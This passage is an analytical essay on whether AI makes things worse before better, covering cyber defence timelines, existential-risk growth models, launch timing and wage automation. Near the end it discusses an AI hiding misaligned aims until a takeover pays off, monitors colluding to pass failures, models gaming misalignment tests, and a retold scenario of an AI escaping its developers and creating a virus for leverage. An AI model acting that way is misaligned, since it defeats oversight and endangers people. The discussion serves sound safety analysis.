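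Repairing flaws is slower than finding them. Along with the Firefox flaws, OpenAI found serious ones in Linux, the software that runs many of the world's servers. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that the company had sent the Linux maintainers proposed fixes for 304 critical flaws and was still working on fixes for others. The programmer and blogger jyn argues that AI can now help find and fix flaws quickly, and that the remaining difficulty is getting the fixes onto people's machines.

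### How much time defenders have

Defenders usually get some warning. The first AI system with a dangerous ability tends to belong to a company that controls who uses it, and systems that anyone can run catch up later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the two the adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner would start the period even earlier if developers can clearly see the capability coming.

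The buffer ends because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding models and building in safeguards. Toner accepts such measures as a way to gain time, but thinks that using them to block access permanently would be intrusive and futile.

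She would spend the time on defences instead. Governments could teach the operators of power and water systems what to expect, pay for defensive tools built on the best AI, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi and colleagues, similarly argues for adaptation alongside controls on what AI systems can do. The paper calls a society's capacity to adapt "resilience".

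Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January, using an index that combines many tests of ability. For cyberattack skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

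On AISI's set of 70 short tasks, which range from beginner level to ones that need an expert with more than ten years' experience, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a long attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. No defenders fought back in the simulation, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company. AISI also didn't tune the open models for the tests, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

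The gap between open-weight and closed models may not be shrinking steadily. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

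A sudden jump makes the measured gap less useful for planning. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest gains ever, with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models followed after four to seven months, they would reach that level between August and November. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether they will. If Epoch's figure is measured back from GLM-5.3's release in August, that model was at the level of the previous January or February, so it had not yet matched the April jump.

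### How much time they need

Some defenders can act within four to seven months, but others need far longer. Suppose organisations start installing a new protection on the day the first dangerous AI system appears, and continue at a steady rate until all of them have it.

| Time until everyone has the protection | Still unprotected after 4 months | Still unprotected after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
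| 1 month | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 33% | 0% |
| 1 year | 67% | 42% |
| 2 years | 83% | 71% |

A browser maker that updates most of its users' computers automatically belongs near the top of the table. To protect users who are slow to update, Mozilla ordinarily keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after fixing it, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Hospitals and factories are nearer the bottom. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one critic's remark that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week.

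New AI systems arrive every few months, and each may expose flaws that earlier ones didn't. An organisation that takes two years to respond would be dealing with several generations of attack at once. Slow organisations would eventually catch up if AI stopped improving, but for the people who depend on them, the bad period could last as long as AI keeps improving at this speed. Toner accepts that the buffer could prove too short, and says she doesn't like our chances if several threats of this kind arrive within a few years.

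### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can lengthen the buffer by letting defenders use a new system first. The example with 100 flaws shows roughly how much this could help. Suppose better AI raises the share of flaws a side can find from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and then 90%, one step every four months. If *a* is the share attackers find and *d* is the share defenders find, attackers have 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) usable flaws.

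If the two sides advance together, that number peaks at 25. If defenders are one step ahead, it peaks at 15, and if they are two steps ahead, it never rises above the original nine. So an eight-month head start would prevent the bad period if defenders repaired everything immediately, while a four-month head start would only make it milder.

Defenders' actual head starts vary. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the model that later broke into Firefox in Epoch's tests. It held back the public release by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is little time for anyone except a fast software company. OpenAI has opened GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers, and Help Net Security reports no plan to release it to the public.

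Early access also protects only the people who get it and the users of their products. A small hospital that runs its own old software gains nothing from Mozilla's work on Firefox. This is one argument for open-weight models, which give every defender the same tools. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. The critic who contrasted hospitals with ransomware gangs calls that overstated. The repair figures support the critic's view, because a tool that finds flaws is more useful to an attacker who can exploit one today than to a defender who needs a year to fix it.

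Attackers can gain more usable flaws without causing a bad period for a whole country. Suppose cybercrime costs a country 0.5% of its income each year, and the cost rises in proportion to the number of flaws attackers hold. If that number rose from nine to 25 at the peak, the cost would rise to 1.4%. People would notice, but the loss would be far smaller than the 5% shortfall in median income that counts as a bad year in the sample forecast. A forecaster who expects cyberattacks alone to cause serious net harm has to argue that damage grows faster than the number of flaws, for example because one attack could shut down the power supply that everything else depends on.

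### Why biology may be different

A single biological attack could do that kind of damage, and there is less reason to expect the defence to regain the advantage. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, the defence is sure to regain it if attackers benefit from thin coverage, defenders can eventually cover every weak point, a fully covered point is safe, and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole.

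They use missiles to show how this can fail. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, two get through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 get through. More effort on both sides keeps favouring the attacker, unless the ship can fire interceptors densely enough to stop every missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

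Pathogens fit the conditions less well than software does. Defenders can search every line of a program, but they can't list every harmful organism and prepare for each. A software update fixes a flaw on every computer that installs it, while a vaccine may protect people only partly. Copying an update costs almost nothing, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered, and AI may speed up its design much more than those steps. A contagious disease also spreads by itself, so stopping nine attacks out of ten might not prevent most of the harm.

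A defence that works whichever pathogen an attacker chooses is the closest thing to complete protection. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, medicines that work against many viruses, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. She says she is no expert and offers them only as a sketch. Governments can start on all of them before AI becomes any more dangerous, but building factories and stockpiles is likely to take longer than the few months by which open models trail the leading ones.

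Attackers in biology also face delays, because they need practical laboratory skills, which they can't copy like a program. When OpenAI released its Deep Research tool, it said its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun. OpenAI based its statement on evaluations of the models. But in a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners who had help from mid-2025 AI models were no more likely to complete the core sequence of laboratory tasks than beginners who didn't.

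The trial is real evidence against the idea that a chatbot turns an amateur into a competent biologist, but it is weaker evidence about the future. So few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the models were well behind those of late 2026. The trial also tested beginners, so it doesn't show how much AI would help someone with laboratory training.

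The dangerous period could therefore begin later in biology than in software, since attackers have more to learn through hands-on practice. It could also last longer, because better AI doesn't by itself produce vaccines, masks or people trained to use them.

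## Check the argument that catastrophic risk rises and then falls

In the catastrophic risk argument, the bad period is a time of unusual danger that might pass without damage. People could live comfortably through it and never learn how close they came to disaster.

Sagan called such a period the "time of perils" in his book *Pale Blue Dot*. He argued that a species that learns enough science to change its planet also becomes able to destroy itself. In his account, some civilisations survive by limiting what their members may do, while others perish. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). He dates the dangerous period from the first atomic bomb test in July 1945 and blames it on humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, at about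 one in six over the next hundred years. He considers AI the largest source of that risk, with about a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe.

One in six per century is roughly 0.18% a year. Ord expects the period to last a few centuries at most, because humanity could not survive that much risk for much longer. If the odds stayed the same, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be only 16%. But the period could also end in extinction, so this does not show that it will end well.

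Anyone defending the hypothesis therefore has to explain why the yearly risk would fall. At a constant yearly risk of 0.2%, humanity would have a 13.5% chance of lasting another thousand years, and catastrophe would be certain in the end. If the risk instead halved every 50 years from that starting point, humanity would have an 87% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

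Aschenbrenner (2019) offered an economic reason in a first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*: people become willing to spend heavily on safety only once they are rich. Leopold Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), the yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their simulation |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Chance of catastrophe per year | About 0.1% today |
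| A | Level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume | Grows by 2% a year |
| x | Share of that maximum that people do consume | 100% until the risk peaks |
| δ̄ | A constant that sets the overall level of risk | 0.00012 |
| α | How strongly technology raises risk | 1 |
| β | How strongly giving up consumption lowers risk | 2 |

People give up consumption when they pay for safeguards, such as monitoring for pandemics, or when they ban a profitable but risky way of producing something. With the values in the table, doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, and consuming only half of what is possible cuts it to a quarter. So if technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, x halves and the risk halves.

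An imaginary planner chooses x each year to give people the best lives over time, counting later years for less than earlier ones. Another number, γ (gamma), sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the simulation's value of 1.5, giving up 1% of consumption hurts about 30% less once consumption has doubled. The future that a catastrophe would destroy has also become more valuable, so a richer society gives up more for the same reduction in risk.

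At first the planner adopts every new technology and gives up nothing for safety, so risk rises as fast as technology does. Eventually some sacrifice becomes worthwhile, and x then falls fast enough to bring the risk down. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have found a similar one in models of pollution.

In the simulation, year 0 is 1949, when two superpowers could first have fought a nuclear war, and risk peaks about 100 years later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the values partly to produce a peak around then, so 2049 is an assumption and not a forecast. From today onwards, humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Applying the model's long-run growth rates from the peak gives roughly this path:

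| | 2049 | 2149 | 2249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology (2049 = 1) | 1 | 7.4 | 55 |
| Share of possible consumption that people enjoy | 100% | 30% | 9% |
| Actual consumption (2049 = 1) | 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Chance of catastrophe per year | 0.18% | 0.12% | 0.08% |

The decline is very slow. By 2149 people give up about 70% of what they could consume, yet the yearly risk has fallen by only a third. The planner accepts this sacrifice because people are still more than twice as rich as in 2049, but it is hard to imagine voters doing so. More than nine tenths of the danger from today onwards comes after the peak.

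For AI to bring only a short dangerous period, risk would have to rise and fall much faster, which could happen if the economy grew faster. If AI raised growth from 2% to 20% a year, the top of Amodei's suggested range, long-run risk would halve about every 17 years instead of every 170. But people would also have to cut the share they consume by about 11% every year, compared with about 1% on the slower path.

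### When risk does not fall

Survival is possible in this model only if γ is greater than 1. If γ equals 1, the yearly risk keeps falling, but so slowly that catastrophe is still certain eventually. If γ is less than 1, extra consumption keeps so much of its value that the planner never buys enough safety, and the risk settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose 1.5 as a central estimate from economics research.

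The model also requires β to be greater than α. Otherwise technology adds danger at least as fast as extra wealth can remove it, and the only way to become safer is to cut existing consumption until almost nothing is left. Nobody has measured either number for AI. This condition is plausible for a danger that money can reduce, such as an accident at a badly run laboratory. It is less plausible if the obstacle is that no one knows how to control a system more intelligent than its makers.

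Growth also has to continue. If technology stops advancing while some yearly risk remains, catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Slow growth may not be enough to avoid this either. With the values in the simulation, technology would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time, so adding the same amount every year would be too slow.

The weakest assumption is that governments choose well. To show how much depends on it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine safeguards that improve over time regardless of what happens to technology. These safeguards make any given technology safer in proportion to the square of the time that has passed. If the danger from technology grows only with the square root of time, survival is possible. If it grows in direct proportion to time or faster, catastrophe is certain. Speeding up technology could therefore move the world from the first case to the second.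 This resembles the common fear that AI companies release new systems every few months while legislatures take years to respond.

A country that gives up consumption to reduce a global danger pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Each country may wait for others to pay, or fear that a rival will use a technology that it gives up itself. So even if every country is rich enough to want more safety, they may all buy less than they want.

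*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers what would happen if AI ran the economy. A system that valued human survival might take the risk of extinction into account in its decisions. But if people permanently set its values before they realised that growth was adding to the danger, it might underestimate the risk and do too little about it.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that supporters of the time of perils hypothesis haven't justified a claim as strong as the one they need, which is that risk will fall very low and stay there. Even if risk dropped tenfold, from 0.2% a year to 0.02%, humanity would have only a 13.5% chance of lasting another 10,000 years. A 90% chance would require keeping the yearly risk at about 0.001%, or one in 100,000, for the whole period.

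Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that reducing risk today has astronomical value because it saves a vast future. If later centuries stay dangerous, surviving this one saves only the few centuries humanity can expect before another catastrophe. But someone who predicts that AI will make things worse before better doesn't have to show that risk will fall low enough to secure a vast future. If they predict a good 22nd century, they can accept a risk of 0.02% a year, which adds up to only about 2% over the century.

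He also examines why risk might fall. Sagan and Ord hope that growing wisdom will reduce it, but wisdom is hard to measure, and it is not obvious that wisdom will overtake power after lagging behind for so long. Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid hitting the Earth, but Thorstad thinks it is unlikely to help against the most worrying dangers, according to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*. A hostile AI, for example, might be able to follow people to Mars.

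He considers the growth model the best argument for the hypothesis but has several objections. The version he criticised treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from technology itself. It also assumed that enough safety work would bring the danger under control. Even if the model described the best policy correctly, governments might not follow it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their revised model withstands his criticism. It only partly withstands the first objection. In the revised model, technology raises risk directly if people keep consuming the same share of what is possible, but risk still falls as technology advances if they keep consuming the same amount. The second objection still applies in a new form, because requiring β to exceed α amounts to assuming that sacrifices can control the danger. They concede the third, and write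 that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusions.

AI adds a possible reason for the fall that doesn't depend on wealth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that a superintelligence with the right aims could help prevent wars, counter new biological weapons and advise on decisions that affect the whole world. The risk could then drop within years. But this works only if people first build such a system safely, which is the most dangerous part of the transition. It also assumes that they don't have to do this again for every later and stronger system.

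### State risk and step risk

People who agree that risk will rise and then fall can still disagree about how fast to move. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He separated state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, from step risk, which comes from taking a particular step, however long it takes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Ord calls the second kind transition risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares the two to mountain climbing, where climbers run some risk on each day they spend high up and some on each stretch they climb.

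Suppose humanity can reach safety in ten years at a risk of 2% a year, or in four years at 4% a year. The chance of surviving the slow path is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 81.7%, so the chance of catastrophe is 18.3%. On the fast path, the chance of catastrophe is lower, at 15.1%, even though each year is twice as dangerous.

We can now add a final step, the launch of a very powerful AI system. The launch carries a 5% risk after ten years of preparation and a 15% risk after four. If a successful launch ends the danger, the slow path becomes the better one.

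| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Years before the launch | 10 | 4 |
| Risk in each year | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of catastrophe before the launch | 18.3% | 15.1% |
| Risk of the launch itself | 5% | 15% |
| Chance of surviving everything | 77.6% | 72.2% |

The fast path would be safer again if its launch risk were below 8.6%. It would also be safer if people wasted the six extra years, because the slow path's launch risk would still be 15% and survival on that path would drop to 69.5%. Delay therefore helps only if people use the time to make the launch safer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes the same point in his model, where slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged unless safety research reduces it.

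Nobody has measured how much a month of research reduces the risk. In one scenario, the final 18 months before AI outclasses top human experts carry a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. The scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan calculates that the risk could fall to 8% if a company first puts all its computing power into safety and then follows the original development path, even if safety research is a good deal less productive than the scenario assumes. These figures show how much the answer depends on that productivity, but they are not evidence of how large the danger is.

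A reader in a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, saw the same division. If growth stopped for a thousand years, risk in the model would keep accumulating at a constant rate, as state risk does. The reader expected the danger to drop nearly to zero, as step risk would, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. The model seems closer to the truth for nuclear weapons, because an arsenal stays dangerous even if nobody improves it. The reader may be closer for AI, if the main danger comes from building a system whose properties nobody yet knows.

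Trammell and Aschenbrenner later added the second kind of danger to their model. They multiply the yearly risk by the speed of technological progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Suppose progress becomes twice as fast, so that humanity passes through each level of technology in half the time:

- If ζ is 1, the risk per year doubles but lasts half as long, so the total does not change.
- If ζ is 2, the risk per year quadruples and the total doubles.
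- If ζ is 0.5, the risk per year rises by 41% and the total falls by 29%.

A good policy response changes the result, because faster progress gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety. Once that spending has begun, speed would add to total risk only if ζ were above 5, given the simulation's values for β and γ. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because they assume that one safeguard can cover many experiments at once. That is true of testing waste water for new diseases, but not of protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself.

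Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write in the abstract of their latest version that the speed of progress that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, took this to mean that people can escape risk by moving faster but not by waiting. The newsletter also quotes a more cautious passage: if danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, faster growth increases transition risk, and there can be a speed beyond which going faster makes humanity less safe.

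The benefit of speed in the 2024 simulation is also small. A sudden leap ten years ahead in every technology raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65%. A one-off risk of just 1.1% from the rush would cancel the whole gain. The result applies to progress in all technologies together, including vaccines and safeguards, so it doesn't show that speeding up AI alone would make anyone safer.

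### Bostrom on when to launch

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence if the only aim is to benefit people alive now. He compares the launch to heart surgery that may kill a patient who will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

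His simplest model allows two choices, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, they face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would be 33%.

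Even a 97% limit doesn't mean that people should launch at once, because they could wait for the system to become safer. Bostrom compares the gain from further safety work with the harm from waiting, mainly the deaths in the meantime. People with 40 years left on average have about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. The table below applies his life expectancies to a system that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched immediately, assuming that safety work cuts the risk by the same percentage every year.

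| Yearly cut in the risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Immediately | 50% |
| 10% | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1% |

An early launch is best if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait achieves nearly everything. The best delay is longest when progress is between these extremes. Over most of the range that Bostrom examines, the best delay is zero or a single-digit number of years. In one extreme case, where the risk is very high and safety work barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

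He then relaxes several assumptions. The best launch date moves later if people care less about distant years, because centuries of extra life then count for less. It also moves later if they value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. It moves earlier if life after the launch is much better as well as longer.

Safety work may also speed up once the finished system exists, because researchers can study the system and use it in their work. Bostrom assumes that safety progress is very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slower. Under many of his settings, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous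 during the wait.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and safety tests give imperfect evidence. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a launch date in advance. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for it. Bostrom's conclusions are more limited than that suggests. When he shared the paper online, he wrote that he had set aside the question of what timing is best for someone who wants to minimise existential risk, and that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. But the paper's central result depends on that omission. It gives no weight to future generations, so the death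 of everyone alive counts as no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

Even people alive now would not all choose the same launch date. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* roughly estimates that humanity as a whole should accept a risk of a few per cent, and it also concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

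Suppose a launch today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and ten years of safety work would cut that to 2%. By Bostrom's figures, about 22% of people alive today would die of ordinary causes during the wait. An average person's chance of reaching the long life is therefore 90% with a launch today and 76% with a launch in ten years. Leaving other dangers aside, humanity's chance of surviving is 90% with a launch today and 98% with the delay. Two people could accept all of these numbers and still disagree about whether to launch now or wait.

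## Weigh the arguments for other orders

In the economic, misuse and catastrophe arguments, the harm comes before the benefits. But someone can accept most of their claims about AI and still expect the harm to come later, to last forever or never to outweigh the benefits.

### Wages that rise until the last human task goes

Suppose a tax adviser needs ten hours to prepare a return, and a machine becomes able to do nine hours of that work at almost no cost. She can now finish ten returns in the time one used to take. If customers want them all at the old price, she earns ten times as much. Once the machine can also do the last hour's work, nobody will pay her more than it costs to run the machine, so automation that had raised her pay until then now cuts it.

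*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Korinek and Suh use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. As computing power grows, machines can take over harder tasks. Products need a mix of tasks, so the ones that only people can do become a bottleneck, and employers pay more for them.

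If machinery is unlimited and products need all tasks in fixed proportions, the wage is

wage = A ÷ share of tasks that only people can do

where A is what a worker would earn without machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage (without machines = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | 1 |

The formula no longer applies in the last row, where a worker competes with machines at everything. In this model, the worker then earns the same as a machine.

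Machinery is limited in practice, so wages start to fall earlier. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of machinery for every worker. Wages climb to almost seven times their starting level by the time machines can do 82% of tasks. They then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%, because too many workers compete for the few tasks left. Output rises throughout and ends 11 times higher than it began.

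Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise by roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

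The same model can therefore produce wages that rise throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. In the bout of automation, wages recover because people keep investing in machines until workers are scarce again at the tasks only they can do. In the two AGI scenarios, no such tasks remain. With the values Korinek and Suh chose to represent today's economy, wages end at about 36% of their present level and stay there, while output grows by 18% a year.

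The speed of automation affects wages even if some tasks always stay human. With the same values, long-run wage growth is fastest, at 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. If they take over 15% each year, wages grow by only 6% a year. If they take over more than 18%, wages collapse because investment can't keep up with automation.

These numbers illustrate how the model works, but they aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured how much computing power every human task would need. The model also assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work at once, so it leaves out the unemployment that makes harm come first in the displacement argument. Korinek and Suh also find that a society could keep wages growing if it reserved enough jobs for people, such as priest or judge. But if a tenth of income went to the owners of resources in fixed supply,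 such as land or minerals, they find that wages would peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

You can't tell from a fall in wages whether AI will make things better before worse or worse before better, because wages fall at some point in both cases. Pay in the occupations where AI already does most of the work is more informative. If that pay rises for years as AI takes over more of the job, the benefits are coming first.

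### Losing influence while living well

People could also become richer while losing control over their future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps even more because institutions can't run without people. About 60% of American national income goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of national income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate.

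AI could remove this dependence through a series of sensible decisions. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because AI chooses better, and its competitors have to do the same or lose business. A ministry lets AI draft regulations because it is faster. This could happen without a hostile AI system or a sudden breakthrough. Public services may improve and crime may fall. But a government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as has happened in some countries funded mainly by oil revenue. If citizens protest, the government may have machines to police them that won't refuse orders.

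Kulveit and colleagues call this disempowerment "relative" as long as people remain comfortable. It becomes "absolute" if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving people struggling to afford necessities in a rich economy. By then people may have no leverage left, as in Sterri's paradox, and their loss of power could be permanent.

A basic income would protect living standards, but it could make the loss of influence worse, because people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Owning shares might not preserve their influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

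In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in this account barely resist. Every feedback loop in it makes the problem worse. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters have more recently gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

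His objection is strong where people can see what they are losing, as they can with jobs. It is weaker where the loss comes with cheaper goods and better services, because there may be no obvious moment to revolt. Jedlička also concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. But he argues that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". In that case, serious harm might come before the technology people feared.

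People whose incomes fall in a worse-then-better transition still have the power to put things right. Gradual disempowerment takes that power away while incomes hold up, so income figures would not reveal it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring influence directly. Researchers could track the share of national output that AI produces, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how far democratic processes still affect what governments do.

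### Good behaviour before power

An AI system with aims its makers would reject has a reason to hide them while it is weak. Suppose, by its own measure, such a system gains 10 points from continuing to cooperate, 100 from a successful takeover, and nothing if people catch it and shut it down. Cooperation is its best choice as long as a takeover has less than a 10% chance of success. Below that chance, it acts like a system that shares its makers' aims, and its years of useful work lead people to give it more responsibility. The harm would come only after the benefits, once that responsibility had made the system powerful.

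The argument requires a system that can pursue a secret aim over a long period. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak doubts that current systems do this. Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, but he doesn't speak for either in the essay. He thinks today's models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat at a task or break an obvious rule to complete it, but doesn't pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated aim. He doesn't think this is because models can't plan. An OpenAI model recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages.

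If Barak is right, developers can use AI systems to monitor one another. Three independent monitors that each catch 80% of failures would together miss only 0.8%. But if the monitors secretly worked with one another and the system they watched, they could let every failure through, and the monitoring record would look just as clean. Barak accepts that models will become harder to test as they get better at understanding their situation. He wants developers to monitor models throughout training, to catch any scheming while the models are still bad at it.

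The deception, scheming and blackmail that Amodei reports seem to contradict Barak's description. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since a model can deceive people to finish the task it was given. That would fit Barak's description, but it would also give the model practice at deceiving people.

Barak expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI systems help to build their successors, because staying the same would be a remarkable coincidence. After ten generations, misalignment would be 2.6 times as bad if it grew by 10% each time, and about a third as bad if it shrank by 10% each time. A rising trend would be a warning that things could get better and then worse, even while the systems remained useful. A falling trend would be reassuring only if a scheming model couldn't recognise the tests for misalignment and pass them on purpose.

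### What a good decade would show

Suppose a forecaster at first considers all four orders equally likely. She gives the first decade a 90% chance of going well under the two orders that start with benefits, and a 20% chance under the two that start with harm, since the harm might arrive late. The decade then goes well.

| Order | Before | After a good decade |
|---|---|---|
| Worse then better | 25% | 9% |
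| Worse throughout | 25% | 9% |
| Better then worse | 25% | 41% |
| Better throughout | 25% | 41% |

She should now think the worse-before-better claim is probably false, but the chance that things end badly is still 50%, as it was before the decade. She would expect ten good years under both "better then worse" and "better throughout", so they don't help her choose between the two. She would learn more from evidence that would differ between them, such as how much influence people keep or how AI systems behave when they believe nobody is watching.

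### Harm without recovery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote the best-known recent case that AI will do harm from which humanity never recovers. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book argues that anyone who builds superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. Barak retells the book's main story, in which an AI called Sable starts wanting to escape. It manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire, then copies itself out of the company's control. It creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and access to physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent, and its robots eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

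No better period can follow extinction, but the period before it could still be good. Someone who believes the book and also thinks that today's AI tools do more good than harm is predicting that AI will make things better, then worse. That prediction becomes "worse throughout" only if the growing risk counts as harm from the start.

A critical review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Justifying the book's title takes high confidence about all three. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that developers fail to align the system, 80% that it would then win, and 80% that nothing beforehand changes the outcome.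 The chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. To be 95% sure of disaster, they would need to be about 98% sure of each step. But a 51% chance of extinction would still be an overwhelming reason for caution, so the objection weakens the book's claim to certainty more than it weakens the warning.

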